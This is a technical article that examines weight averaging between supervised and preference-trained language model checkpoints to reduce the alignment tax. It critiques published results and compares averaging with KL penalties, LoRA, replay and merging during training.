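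The tests on Zephyr-7B-β, a larger model tuned with DPO, suggest the same. With α = 0.2 and a separate share for each part of the network, reading comprehension rose from 37.47 to 38.93. The plot for the full sweep reaches about 42. If the supervised model scores near that top value, the merged model regained about a third of the loss, which is closer to the one fifth that a straight line would give at w = 0.8 than to the four fifths at w = 0.2. GPT-4 also preferred the merged model's answers slightly more often than Zephyr's own, which would be odd if w = 0.2 and the merged model had lost 80% of its preference training.

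The paper's diagram of the method also suggests that α is the share of θ0. The diagram gives the input layers 70% of θ0 and the output layers 30%, and in the experiments the input layers always get an α at least as high as that of the output layers. The diagram and the experiments agree only under this reading of α, although the diagram's numbers may be arbitrary.

The mix-up, if it is one, probably comes from the paper's first version, *Speciality vs Generality* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023), which wrote the average as αθ0 + (1 − α)θ, with α on the starting weights. That version covered an image classifier and a language model fine-tuned on medical questions, with no RLHF. The plots or the code may have kept the old convention after the formula changed. The printed formulas contain at least one other slip. The shares for the different parts of the network should average α, but the expression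 for computing them makes them add up to α.

The evidence favors w = 0.8 but doesn't prove it, and the formula as printed gives w = 0.2. The two models would behave very differently, so anyone following the advice should test both. The released code and the scores behind the plots might settle which value is right.

### Why the exact starting checkpoint matters

The alignment tax is the difference between two scores, so any error in the score of θ0 changes the measured tax by the same amount. Raj and colleagues made such an error, and published the correction, for a 30-billion-parameter model covering English and eight Indian languages. Reinforcement learning started from a checkpoint saved partway through the last epoch of supervised training, but their first comparison used the checkpoint from the end of the previous epoch as the baseline. Correcting the baseline considerably changed the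 measured effect of reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Change from wrong baseline | Change from right baseline |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | −0.78 | +9.47 |
| CrossSum-Indic (summaries) | −10.87 | +5.81 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | +2.26 | −0.12 |
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | +40.00 | +1.46 |

Correcting the baseline turned an apparent small alignment tax on MMLU into a gain of more than nine points and nearly erased a large apparent gain on AIME. If the tuned model's own scores stayed the same, the wrong baseline had scored about 87 on MMLU and 34 on AIME, against 77 and 73 for the right one. Two checkpoints from one supervised training run can evidently differ by that much, and in opposite directions on different tests.

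The mistake was also hard to spot because nearly all the baseline scores matched between result files, which seemed to confirm the comparison. The model's file path, recorded when the tests ran, revealed the error.

A wrong baseline can also change whether an averaged model appears to lie above or below the chord. In the earlier example, the chord runs from a reward of 1 and a score of 60 to a reward of 3 and a score of 50, so it passes through 55 at a reward of 2. An averaged model that scores 57 at that reward is two points above the chord. If someone mistakenly plots a checkpoint with a score of 66 as θ0, the chord rises to 58 there, and the same model appears to be one point below it.

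Using the wrong checkpoint in the average causes a different kind of error, because it changes the models. If the average uses the wrong file θ0′ instead of θ0, every averaged model is off by (1 − w)(θ0′ − θ0). This is a fifth of the difference between the two files at w = 0.8 and four fifths at w = 0.2.

Lin and colleagues don't make clear which checkpoint the PPO curve for OpenLLaMA-3B starts from. Before PPO, they fine-tuned the model for one epoch on the preferred responses in the preference data to make training more stable. They describe the starting point for averaging only as the model after instruction tuning. If that is the ShareGPT model, the PPO curve includes the effect of the extra fine-tuning, and any skill lost during it counts toward PPO's alignment tax. If it is the model after the extra fine-tuning, the PPO and RSF curves start from different checkpoints.

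## Averaging compared with regularization, LoRA, replay and KL penalties

Averaging takes place after preference training. Most other remedies for the alignment tax change the training itself, either by limiting how far the model can move from θ0 or by mixing in earlier training data. Lin and colleagues compared averaging with eight of these remedies on OpenLLaMA-3B.

| Rival | What it changes in training | Settings tried |
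|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | keeps a model from an earlier round | rounds 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| L1 penalty | charges for the sum of all weight changes | 0.04, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 1 |
| L2 penalty | charges for the straight-line distance from θ0 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.1 |
| LoRA | confines the changes to small added matrices | ranks 16 to 512 |
| Moving average | averages the weights as training goes along | not given |
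| Distillation | charges for outputs that differ from θ0's | 10⁻⁵, 10⁻³, 10⁻¹ |
| KL penalty (PPO only) | charges for answers that θ0 finds unlikely | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 |
| Replay | adds pretraining text to every batch | 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the alignment data |

The alternatives to averaging all reduced the alignment tax, but they also lost some reward. The paper concludes that the Pareto front of averaging "supersedes nearly all other methods". It doesn't name the exceptions, and it shows the results in plots without a table of scores, so the evidence on any single alternative is fairly limited.

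### Rivals that limit the change in the weights

Early stopping is the only alternative in the table that needs as little extra compute as averaging, because the intermediate models already exist. Translation and reading comprehension fell throughout training, so stopping early preserved more of those skills but gave a lower reward. Common-sense accuracy rose at first, and a model saved during that rise has both higher reward and higher accuracy than θ0. The two methods can also be combined by averaging θ0 with the model saved at any round.

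The L1 and L2 penalties add a term to the fine-tuning loss:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) + \lambda\,\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert,$$

where y* is the winning response to prompt x and λ is the strength of the penalty. The L1 version adds up the absolute changes, which tends to leave many weights where they were. The L2 version takes the square root of the summed squares, which mostly holds back the large changes. (The paper prints the objective as maximizing reward *plus* this term, which would pay the model for moving away from θ0. The plus sign is correct in a loss, so it probably slipped in from there.)

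If training with an L2 penalty perfectly minimizes the sum of the fine-tuning loss and the penalty, it reaches the lowest fine-tuning loss possible at that distance from the starting weights. Averaging doesn't guarantee this, because it shrinks every weight change by the same factor, whether or not the change was useful.

Suppose unpenalized training moves two weights by 0.010 each, and the loss is nine times as sensitive to the first as to the second. The usual squared penalty, at a moderate strength, keeps 0.009 of the first change and 0.005 of the second. An averaged model at the same distance from θ0 keeps about 0.0073 of each, and its remaining loss is more than twice as high.

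If averaging beats a well-tuned L2 penalty on translation, distance from θ0 must be a poor guide to how much translation skill the model has lost. But the penalty may have been poorly tuned, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Lin and colleagues also don't state whether their code sums the L1 changes over all 3 billion weights or averages them. A strength of 0.1 is enormous if the code sums them and negligible if it averages them.

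Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns an addition to each weight matrix in the form of a product of two thin matrices,

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

For a 3,000 × 3,000 matrix, full training can change 9 million numbers. With LoRA at rank 16, B is 3,000 × 16 and A is 16 × 3,000, so training adjusts 96,000 numbers. At rank 512, it adjusts about 3.1 million.

Lin and colleagues first added these matrices only to the feed-forward blocks. Of the ranks they tried, from 16 to 512, only 512 gave a reasonable reward. When they added the matrices to the attention blocks as well, rank 16 was enough. The choice of layers evidently mattered a lot, so rank alone is not a good measure of how tightly LoRA restrains a model.

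LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full training. In the PPO experiments, LoRA used 10⁻⁵ and full training used 10⁻⁶, and LoRA also made twice as many passes over each batch. In the RSF experiments, however, both used 10⁻⁵. Those LoRA models may therefore have been undertrained, which would explain why so many ranks reached only a low reward.

LoRA also allows averaging without further training. Multiplying BA by w before adding it to W₀ gives exactly the average of θ0 and the LoRA model, with weight w on the LoRA model. One LoRA run can therefore produce a trade-off curve, but the comparison includes only separate runs at different ranks.

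The moving average is the least documented rival. It keeps a second set of weights, θ̄, and nudges it toward the current model after every update:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \rho\,\bar\theta + (1-\rho)\,\theta.$$

In this general form, θ0's share of the final average depends on ρ. Over the 1,280 updates of the RSF run, that share would be about 28% with ρ = 0.999 and almost nothing with ρ = 0.99. Lin and colleagues call the method stochastic moving averaging, credit it to Noukhovitch and colleagues, and report that it does worse than their own. But they give no value for ρ, and the plot they refer to has no curve by that name. It has one labeled "MoA", presumably the same method, and another labeled "Graft", probably a method for keeping only the most important weight changes, but the paper doesn't explain either label.

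Another alternative is AdaMerging, a more elaborate form of averaging that learns a separate mixing weight for each layer from examples of a task. Lin and colleagues used it to learn 26 mixing weights from labeled reading comprehension data, with the overall average fixed at one of three values. The resulting models did poorly on common sense, which suggests that tuning the mixture on one skill doesn't reliably help others. However, the common-sense scores cover such a narrow range that the size of the failure is hard to judge.

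### Rivals that limit the change in the outputs

A model's weights can move a long way without much effect on what it writes, so some methods restrain the outputs instead. Distillation treats θ0 as a teacher and adds this penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

$$\lambda\,\lVert \pi_\theta(x) - \pi_{\theta_0}(x) \rVert_2^2.$$

The three penalty strengths are 10⁻⁵, 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹. If π stands for probabilities, as it does elsewhere in the paper, the squared distance between two distributions is at most 2, so the penalty adds at most 0.00002, 0.002 or 0.2 per predicted word. Ordinary fine-tuning loss is around 1, so the two weaker settings would be practically the same as no penalty, and the experiment as described barely tests distillation. The code may have done something more sensible than the formula, since distillation often compares the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and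 these can differ by far more.

The KL penalty has a closer relationship with averaging. If training maximized reward minus the penalty perfectly, the result would be

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Now compare the ideal models for β = 0.05 and β = 0.2. Substituting one formula into the other gives

$$\pi_{0.2} \propto \pi_0^{\,0.75}\;\pi_{0.05}^{\,0.25}.$$

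The model trained with the stronger penalty, β = 0.2, is a mixture of the supervised checkpoint θ0 and the model trained with β = 0.05, which has a weight of 0.05/0.2, or one quarter. The mixture multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. If training with β = 0.05 makes an answer 16 times as likely as it was under θ0, training with β = 0.2 makes it only twice as likely, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

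When two checkpoints are close together, averaging their weights is much like averaging their raw output scores, which applies the same multiplicative mixture one word at a time. In theory, averaging with w = 0.25 should therefore roughly approximate a run with four times the KL penalty. The penalized run should be at least as good on the measures it optimizes, since a perfectly trained model has the highest reward possible for its KL divergence from θ0.

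Lin and colleagues found instead that averaging was much more effective than raising the penalty. One likely reason is that their PPO training was unstable and far from perfect. A more fundamental one is that the penalty is computed only on answers to the preference prompts, so it doesn't directly constrain the model when it translates French, whereas averaging moves the weights back toward θ0 for every kind of input. Distillation on the same prompts has the same limitation as the penalty.

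This comparison is also narrower than it sounds. It covers reading comprehension only, and the three penalties didn't all get the same treatment:

| KL coefficient | Full training | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | no separate point | plotted |
| 0.1 | plotted | plotted |
| 0.2 | plotted | plotted |

The missing run probably supplied θ1 for the averaging curve, because 0.05 was the smallest penalty at which PPO trained properly. If so, every averaged model used weights already trained with a KL penalty, and the comparison is between averaging on top of a weak penalty and a stronger penalty alone. That comparison is useful, but it isn't evidence that averaging can replace the penalty.

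The ordinary KL penalty is also no longer the strongest version available. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that PPO confines a model twice over. The KL penalty ties it to the starting model, while PPO's limit on each update ties it to the current one. As the current model moves away from the start, fewer and fewer models satisfy both. They replace the single penalty with a split one,

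$$\beta\Big(a\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0) + (1-a)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_t)\Big),$$

where π_t is the current model and a is the share of the penalty that pulls toward θ0. They prove that this is the same as a single penalty toward a multiplicative mixture of π₀ and π_t, so the anchor moves along with training.

They tried two versions on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, one with PPO's usual limit on updates and one without, and tested each model on 1,000 prompts. The larger Qwen2-72B-Instruct judged the answers.

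| Method | Mean reward | Wins against starting model | Wins against standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 9.070 | 80.87% | |
| Split penalty, no update limit | 9.522 | 88.40% | 58.52% |
| Split penalty with update limit | 9.581 | 90.37% | 60.39% |

The gap in reward grew as the models moved further from the start. He and colleagues then built the split penalty into a method that is closer to RSF. It fine-tunes the model on its own responses, and gives each response the weight

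$$\left(\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{a} \exp\!\left(\frac{A(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where A is the response's reward minus the average reward for that prompt, put on a standard scale. RSF gives the best response a weight of 1 and the rest 0. Here a good response counts for less if the model has drifted toward it. With a = 0.1, a response that has become ten times as likely as it was under θ0 loses about a fifth of its weight.

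This matters for the comparison with averaging because Lin and colleagues tested KL penalties only with PPO, while their main experiments used RSF. On a general set of instructions, the weighted method beat its starting model in 54.2% of length-adjusted comparisons, compared with 49.8% for iterated best-of-n fine-tuning, which is essentially RSF. Some pull toward θ0 was still necessary, because with a = 0 the model wrote needlessly long answers, 8% of which failed to end properly.

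The work by He and colleagues doesn't settle whether averaging is better, because their main experiments compare reinforcement-learning and preference-learning methods without including averaging, replay or LoRA. Their Pareto fronts also plot reward against KL divergence, not against translation or reading scores. But their results do show that a better-designed KL penalty can perform much better than the kind that averaging beat.

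### Replay

Replay is the rival with the best claim to preserve old skills, because it keeps practising them. Its objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining text}}\big[\log \pi_\theta\big],$$

so the model gets credit both for reward and for predicting ordinary text well. In practice, Lin and colleagues set λ through the amount of data. With λ = 4, every batch contained four times as much pretraining text as alignment data.

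The paper's third version contradicts itself on whether averaging beat replay at reading comprehension. Its introduction claims that averaging did better on reading comprehension and translation, but its results section reports that replay was better on reading comprehension and worse on common sense and translation. The final version keeps the results section's account and no longer names the skills in the introduction.

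| Skill | Third version, introduction | Results sections of both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | averaging | replay |
| Common sense | replay (by implication) | averaging |
| Translation | averaging | averaging |

The introduction most likely named the wrong skill. The results sections are more reliable because they discuss the plots skill by skill and the later version repeats them. But "two out of three" still overstates averaging's advantage over replay, because the common-sense scores are so close that averaging's win there may not mean much. That leaves replay with one solid win, in reading comprehension, and averaging with one, in translation.

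Lin and colleagues attribute replay's weakness to the size of the pretraining data. OpenLLaMA-3B was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and they put the alignment data at 400 million tokens. They say in one place that fourfold replay covers about 0.01% of the pretraining data and in another that it covers about 0.03%, but neither figure follows from their token counts.

| Replay multiple | Replayed tokens | Share of 1.2 trillion |
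|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100 million | 0.008% |
| 0.5 | 200 million | 0.017% |
| 1 | 400 million | 0.033% |
| 2 | 800 million | 0.067% |
| 4 | 1.6 billion | 0.133% |

The 0.03% figure fits a replay multiple of 1, and the 0.01% figure fits a multiple of 0.25. Fourfold replay covers about 0.13%, which is at least four times the figure in the paper.

The 400 million figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the experiment. The RSF run produced 20,480 winning responses, which would have to average nearly 20,000 tokens each to reach that total, but the blocks of text in instruction tuning were only 2,048 tokens long. If the figure counts all 655,360 sampled responses, the average is a plausible 610 tokens with the prompt, but the losing responses weren't training data. If replay was four times the winning responses, then even at 2,048 tokens each it came to 168 million tokens, or 0.014% of the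 pretraining data. The true coverage could therefore be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.13%.

Coverage is a poor explanation anyway, because a random sample contains about the same proportion of French as the whole collection, even if it is a small fraction of that collection. How well replay preserves a skill depends on how much practice that skill gets. If one token in a thousand helps with translation, only 1.6 million of 1.6 billion replayed tokens do. A developer who cared about translation could replay more translated text, but would have to know in advance which skills to protect, which averaging doesn't require.

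Replay also has an advantage on reading comprehension, because it might repair damage that came before RLHF. Instruction tuning may already have damaged this skill, as it did in InstructGPT on the DROP test, and both θ0 and θ1 would then contain that damage. Averaging pulls the model back toward θ0, while replay trains it on the kind of text it learned to read from before instruction tuning.

The InstructGPT results suggest that the replay in this comparison may have been too weak. With eight pretraining examples per reinforcement-learning episode and a multiplier of 27.8, Ouyang and colleagues recovered about 80% of the zero-shot translation performance that their supervised model had lost under PPO. The models differ greatly in size, and the two replay scales aren't directly comparable. Still, the strongest replay setting for OpenLLaMA-3B was four to one with no multiplier, and stronger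 replay might have done better on the one skill where averaging was clearly ahead.

### How fair the comparison was

Lin and colleagues trained most of the competing models (those using the penalties, LoRA, distillation and apparently replay) on the winning responses from the finished RSF run, instead of putting them through the RSF loop like θ1. This avoided sampling and scoring new responses for every setting, but it probably put the competing methods at a disadvantage in two ways.

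First, the collection mixes weak responses from early rounds with strong ones from late rounds. The original run had stopped training on the weak ones by the time it reached θ1. A model that imitates the whole collection would probably earn less reward than θ1 even without a penalty, so the competing methods may have been limited to lower rewards from the start.

Second, the late responses came from a model that had already changed a lot, and θ0 would have assigned many of them low probability. Learning them directly could require larger changes to the weights than learning them one round at a time, which risks more forgetting. The comparison lacks a control model retrained on the same responses with no remedy. Averaging that model with θ0 would allow averaging and the other remedies to be compared under the same training. If the resulting curve fell well below the original averaging curve,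 part of averaging's lead would come from the RSF loop.

The tuning also favored averaging. Lin and colleagues chose the RSF learning rate from three candidates but list no new search for the other methods, even though adding a penalty or a large amount of pretraining text can change which rate works best. They also tried only three to five strengths for each of these methods. A longer search could only improve the other methods' fronts. Distillation and replay are the most likely to benefit, because even their strongest settings look weak.

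The L1, L2, distillation and replay settings took 18 training runs in total, and the five replay runs alone processed almost 13 times as much text as a single plain run on the alignment data. Averaging produced its entire curve from a θ1 that already existed. This is a real advantage for someone with one finished model and a small budget. However, the comparison doesn't show which method is best after thorough tuning, because the other methods weren't thoroughly tuned.

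Averaging also produces more points to choose from, so noise is more likely to inflate its best score. If the noise is independent and of equal size, the best of ten scores is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the true value, and the best of three is 0.85 above it. The real effect is smaller because points along a curve have different true scores. It would matter most for common sense, where the scores are closest together, and least for translation.

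Measuring alignment by reward disadvantages KL penalties in particular, because the proxy reward does not increase when a penalty keeps the model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

Averaging can be combined with most of these methods, since any model trained with replay, LoRA or a penalty can be averaged with θ0 afterwards. This is the issue most likely to change the ranking. In the earlier invented example, θ0 has a reward of 1 and a score of 60, and θ1 has a reward of 3 and a score of 50. Suppose that the curve from plain averaging bends outward, peaking 2 points above the straight line between them, and that a replay model has a reward of 2.6 and a score of 53.

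| Reward | Plain averaging | Replay alone | Replay, then averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 53.3 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| 1.8 | 57.9 | no model | 58.5 |

Replay alone does slightly worse than averaging in the direct comparison. But if the curve from θ0 to the replay model bends outward by the same 2 points, replay followed by averaging does best at a reward of 1.8. The bend might be smaller, because replay has already removed some of the loss that averaging would otherwise repair. Even so, adding the averaged models can't make the replay front worse.

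The PPO experiment probably already combined two remedies this way, with averaging on top of a KL penalty of 0.05. Replay followed by averaging is a more interesting combination to test, because each method did better on a different skill. It would need the pretraining data and a new training run, but the averaging step would require no further training.

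## What later tests on other models found

The comparison on OpenLLaMA-3B covered one small model, and its alignment score almost certainly came from the same reward model used in training. Tests on larger models with other judges had more mixed results, partly because preference training damaged some of those models much less.

### Zephyr-7B, with outside judges

Zephyr-7B-β is a chat model that Hugging Face made by running DPO on a supervised version of Mistral-7B. Both checkpoints are public, so Lin and colleagues could average them without training anything. They measured alignment with PairRM, an open preference model that picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Zephyr's training didn't use PairRM, so this measure doesn't favor θ1 the way the training reward model did.

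The tests covered six mixing weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and the paper describes the result of uniform averaging as "a strong Pareto front". Giving each part of the network its own mixing weight did better. But that method chooses its mixing weights to maximize the alignment score, so if PairRM supplied the score, the method had an advantage on this test. The plots compare only these two kinds of averaging, so they don't show whether averaging still beats LoRA, replay or a KL penalty at 7 billion parameters.

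Lin and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a judge on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test with 805 prompts. The win rate is how often the judge prefers the model's answer to one from GPT-4. Their GPT-4 quota was limited, so they tested only one merged version of Zephyr-7B-β, with an average α of 0.2, and one of Zephyr-7B-Gemma, a similar model built on Google's Gemma-7B.

| Measure | Zephyr-7B-β | Zephyr-7B-β, merged | Zephyr-7B-Gemma | Zephyr-7B-Gemma, merged |
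|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate (%) | 8.10 | 9.32 | 11.3 | 11.5 |
| Reading (F1) | 37.47 | 38.93 | 41.15 | 42.45 |
| Common sense (%) | 66.34 | 66.55 | 66.3 | 66.4 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 36.55 | 37.23 | 38.09 | 38.71 |

Both merged models used different shares for different layers, so the GPT-4 results don't directly test uniform averaging.

All eight scores went up, but the gains in win rate are small. The rise from 8.10% to 9.32% is about 10 prompts out of 805, and the rise from 11.3% to 11.5% is fewer than two. A win rate near 8% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about one percentage point. The results are therefore better evidence that merging didn't noticeably reduce preference than that it increased it. If α was the share of θ0, as the plots for OpenLLaMA-3B suggest, the merged models are about 80% θ1, so it isn't surprising that they kept most of the effect of DPO.

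The table also has no scores for the supervised models, so readers can't calculate how much of the preference gain the merged models kept or what share of the alignment tax they recovered.

### The Qwen team's test

Lu and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team ran a broader test, applying DPO to Qwen1.5-1.8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used about 61,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a set of answers that GPT-4 had ranked. They took the Zephyr team's version of the dataset, so the two studies have very similar preference data.

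The two Qwen models had only been instruction-tuned. Meta had already trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences before releasing it, so its "before" checkpoint isn't the usual supervised checkpoint. Averaging back toward it reduces only the effect of the extra DPO.

Lu and colleagues used twelve public benchmarks and their own test for code-switching, which means slipping into the wrong language partway through an answer. The tests fall into seven categories, including an agent category that measures whether a model calls software functions correctly. Each cell in the table lists the scores of the starting model, the DPO model, and a linear merge of the two, in that order.

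| Category | Qwen1.5-1.8B | Qwen1.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 37.3, 37.8, 36.1 | 65.5, 69.3, 68.1 | 67.8, 68.3, 67.2 |
| Code | 7.8, 8.4, 8.4 | 23.0, 22.1, 24.0 | 39.5, 39.3, 39.1 |
| Instruction following | 23.1, 23.1, 23.9 | 34.3, 38.0, 35.7 | 68.3, 68.4, 68.7 |
| Reading comprehension | 52.2, 50.8, 50.5 | 69.2, 71.9, 69.8 | 81.2, 81.7, 80.5 |
| Knowledge | 43.1, 43.2, 43.0 | 59.1, 59.4, 59.2 | 65.7, 65.7, 65.2 |
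| Agent | 70.8, 67.5, 70.5 | 74.6, 76.3, 77.8 | 39.5, 40.9, 40.1 |
| No code-switching | 58.6, 61.9, 61.9 | 75.0, 71.7, 72.5 | 41.8, 41.4, 36.9 |
| Average | 41.8, 41.8, 42.0 | 57.3, 58.4, 58.2 | 57.7, 58.0, 56.8 |

In these results, there was little alignment tax to recover. DPO left the smallest model's average score unchanged and raised the averages of the other two. Scores fell in only a few categories, by at most 3.3 points.

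Merging did recover some of those losses. On agent tasks, the 1.8B model lost 3.3 points and the linear merge regained 3.0 of them, a recovery fraction of 91%. The 7B model lost 3.3 points on code-switching, and the merge regained only 0.8. On code, the 7B model lost 0.9 points and the merge gained 1.9, a recovery fraction of over 200%. With losses this small, the fraction mostly reflects noise.

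The code-switching test has only 244 queries, so each score has a standard error of about 3 points, yet the test counts as much in the average as all three math tests together. On Llama 3, the linear merge scored well below both parent models on this test, by about 11 queries. This gap accounts for about half of the merge's drop in average score from the DPO model. Differences of a few tenths of a point in the averages therefore mean little.

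The choice of metric may also have hidden some of the alignment tax. Lin and colleagues scored reading comprehension with F1, which penalizes extra words. Lu and colleagues counted how many keywords from the reference answer appeared in the response, so extra words could not lower the score. A model that became wordier during preference training would score lower on F1 and perhaps higher on the keyword count. This could be why reading comprehension fell in Lin and colleagues' study but rose for two of the three models in Lu and colleagues' study.

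### What merging cost in preference

Lu and colleagues tried three ways of merging. Linear merging adds the two models' changes to the pretrained weights, θ_pre:

$$\theta_{\text{pre}} + (1-w)(\theta_0-\theta_{\text{pre}}) + w(\theta_1-\theta_{\text{pre}}) = (1-w)\,\theta_0 + w\,\theta_1.$$

The pretrained weights cancel, so this is plain averaging. DARE first sets a random selection of each model's changes to zero and scales up the rest. TIES keeps only the largest changes, and where a weight changed in opposite directions in the two models, it keeps the larger change, such as an increase of 0.03 over a decrease of 0.01.

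Two automated judges measured preference. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores conversations out of 10. AlpacaEval 2.0 gives a win rate, adjusted here so that length alone doesn't raise it. Each cell below lists the benchmark average, then MT-Bench, then AlpacaEval. KL, LoRA and ChildTuning are alternatives applied during DPO. ChildTuning randomly discards part of each training update.

| Method | Qwen1.5-1.8B | Qwen1.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
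|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.8, 4.37, 3.99 | 57.3, 6.97, 10.71 | 57.7, 7.97, 22.92 |
| DPO | 41.8, 4.59, 4.79 | 58.4, 7.18, 11.66 | 58.0, 8.04, 24.10 |
| Tuned KL penalty | 42.2, 4.59, 4.81 | 58.5, 6.95, 11.74 | 59.0, 8.12, 23.08 |
| LoRA | 41.7, 4.52, 4.56 | 58.6, 7.04, 11.33 | 58.6, 8.11, 23.94 |
| ChildTuning | 42.1, 4.62, 4.75 | 58.3, 7.07, 11.55 | 58.2, 8.18, 25.05 |
| Linear merge | 42.0, 4.56, 3.83 | 58.2, 6.90, 10.01 | 56.8, 8.15, 24.12 |
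| DARE merge | 42.0, 4.68, 4.07 | 58.6, 7.05, 10.07 | 58.5, 8.18, 24.28 |
| TIES merge | 41.7, 4.49, 4.38 | 59.0, 6.97, 10.31 | 58.0, 8.05, 24.31 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that a one-off merge reduces the tax but also gives up much of the preference gain. The Qwen models' AlpacaEval scores support the claim about lost preference gain. On the 1.8B model, TIES lost about half of the gain from DPO, DARE lost 90% and linear merging lost all of it. On the 7B model, all three merges scored below the starting model. But on Llama 3, none of the merges lost any of the gain.

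However, these percentages are very uncertain because they are calculated from AlpacaEval gains of only about one point each. Lu and colleagues estimate that inconsistency in the judge alone gives an AlpacaEval score a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.7. The clearest result is for the 7B model, where the three merges averaged 10.13, about 1.5 points below DPO. That gap is too large to dismiss as noise, but the merges may not be worse than the starting model.

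MT-Bench scores vary less, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, and they lead to a different conclusion for the smallest model. On that model, the linear merge kept 86% of the gain, and DARE scored higher than DPO itself. On the 7B model, linear merging and TIES kept none of the gain, and DARE kept 38%. The claim that merging loses much of the preference gain therefore holds under both judges for only one of the three models.

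The table also compares averaging with LoRA and KL penalties, both of which it beat on OpenLLaMA-3B. On both Qwen models, the tuned KL penalty scored higher than the linear merge on all three measures, and on the 7B model LoRA did too. Most of these margins are small, but on AlpacaEval the KL penalty led by 1.0 and 1.7 points. On Llama 3, the linear merge had slightly higher preference scores than either alternative but a benchmark average about 2 points lower. These results suggest that the OpenLLaMA-3B ranking may not apply to other models, but Lu and colleagues publish only one setting per method, so the Pareto fronts can't be compared.

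### Merging at every training step

Lu and colleagues' own proposal is to merge during training. In its simplest form, that would mean averaging the model with θ0 after every update:

$$\theta^{(t)} = (1-c)\big(\theta^{(t-1)} + \Delta\theta\big) + c\,\theta_0,$$

where Δθ is the ordinary update and c is a very small share of θ0. Multiplying out gives the previous weights, plus (1 − c)Δθ, plus a pull of c(θ0 − θ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾) back toward θ0. They found this unstable, and it also required keeping the pretrained weights in memory. The method they adopted is

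$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} + (1-c)\,F(\Delta\theta) + c\,F(\theta_0-\theta_{\text{pre}}),$$

where F discards some of the changes. OnDARE discards them at random. OnTIES keeps the largest ones and resolves conflicts between opposite signs.

They present the second formula as a relaxed version of the first, but its last term no longer depends on how far the model has moved from θ0. At the first step, when the model is still θ0, the original term is zero, while the new term pushes the model past θ0 in the direction that instruction tuning had taken it. The method is better understood as adding a bit more instruction tuning at each step than as repeatedly returning to θ0.

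The amount added is tiny. In their tests, the benchmark average was highest at c = 5 × 10⁻⁷. With 61,000 comparisons in batches of 128, one pass through the data has about 480 updates, and at that setting they add at most 0.024% of the original instruction-tuning change. Yet the results are better than those of plain DPO on nearly every measure:

| Method | Qwen1.5-1.8B | Qwen1.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
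|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.8, 4.59, 4.79 | 58.4, 7.18, 11.66 | 58.0, 8.04, 24.10 |
| OnDARE | 42.3, 4.83, 4.84 | 59.5, 7.30, 11.94 | 59.3, 8.23, 24.94 |
| OnTIES | 42.1, 4.74, 4.91 | 58.9, 7.10, 12.57 | 58.0, 8.20, 25.67 |

(The paper's main table has the two AlpacaEval scores for Llama 3 the other way round, with 25.67 for OnDARE.)

ChildTuning is a rough control, because OnDARE with c = 0 is almost the same method. OnDARE's benchmark average was higher than ChildTuning's by 0.2, 1.2 and 1.1 points on the three models, and its MT-Bench score by 0.21, 0.23 and 0.05. The extra term therefore seems to help, although it's hard to see how such a small term could. The code may scale it differently from the printed formula, or training may have run for many passes. Some values of c do harm. In a test of several values on the 1.8B model, the worst reduced the benchmark average to 7.4 and the MT-Bench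 score to 1.00, the lowest possible.

Another experiment varied how often the weights were merged, from every 5 updates to every 200. Merging less often lowered MT-Bench scores substantially but had less effect on the other benchmarks. Frequent merging therefore seems to matter more for raising preference scores than for preventing forgetting.

Merging during training helped most when the KL penalty was weak. With a β of 0.1, OnTIES and ordinary training gave the 7B model similar results. With a β of 0.001, ordinary training lowered its MT-Bench score to 6.25, well below the starting model's 6.97, while OnTIES kept it above 6.9. The method was less reliable with other training objectives. With IPO, a relative of DPO, OnDARE lowered the benchmark average from 58.1 to 57.0 and barely changed the MT-Bench score. With KTO, which learns from answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs, OnDARE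 raised both scores.

Merging this way gives up averaging's main practical advantage, which is needing no further training. The merging has to be part of the preference run from the start, keeps an extra set of weights in memory, and produces one model per run instead of a range of trade-offs between alignment and capability.

### Why the two studies differ

Both teams found that averaging trades preference against benchmark performance, but they disagree on how much preference a model loses when it recovers a given amount of benchmark performance. Lin and colleagues claim it can lose none, whereas Lu and colleagues found that it can lose the whole preference gain.

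The mixing weight could account for much of this. If preference changed in a straight line between the two checkpoints, a merge at w = 0.8 would lose 20% of the gain and a merge at w = 0.3 would lose 70%. Lu and colleagues searched weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 but don't report which one they used or how they chose it. Choosing by benchmark average could have favored merges with a large share of θ0. The weight can't be inferred from the scores, because on the 7B model the linear merge lies 68% of the way from the starting model to the DPO model on math, 38% on instruction following and 22% on reading.

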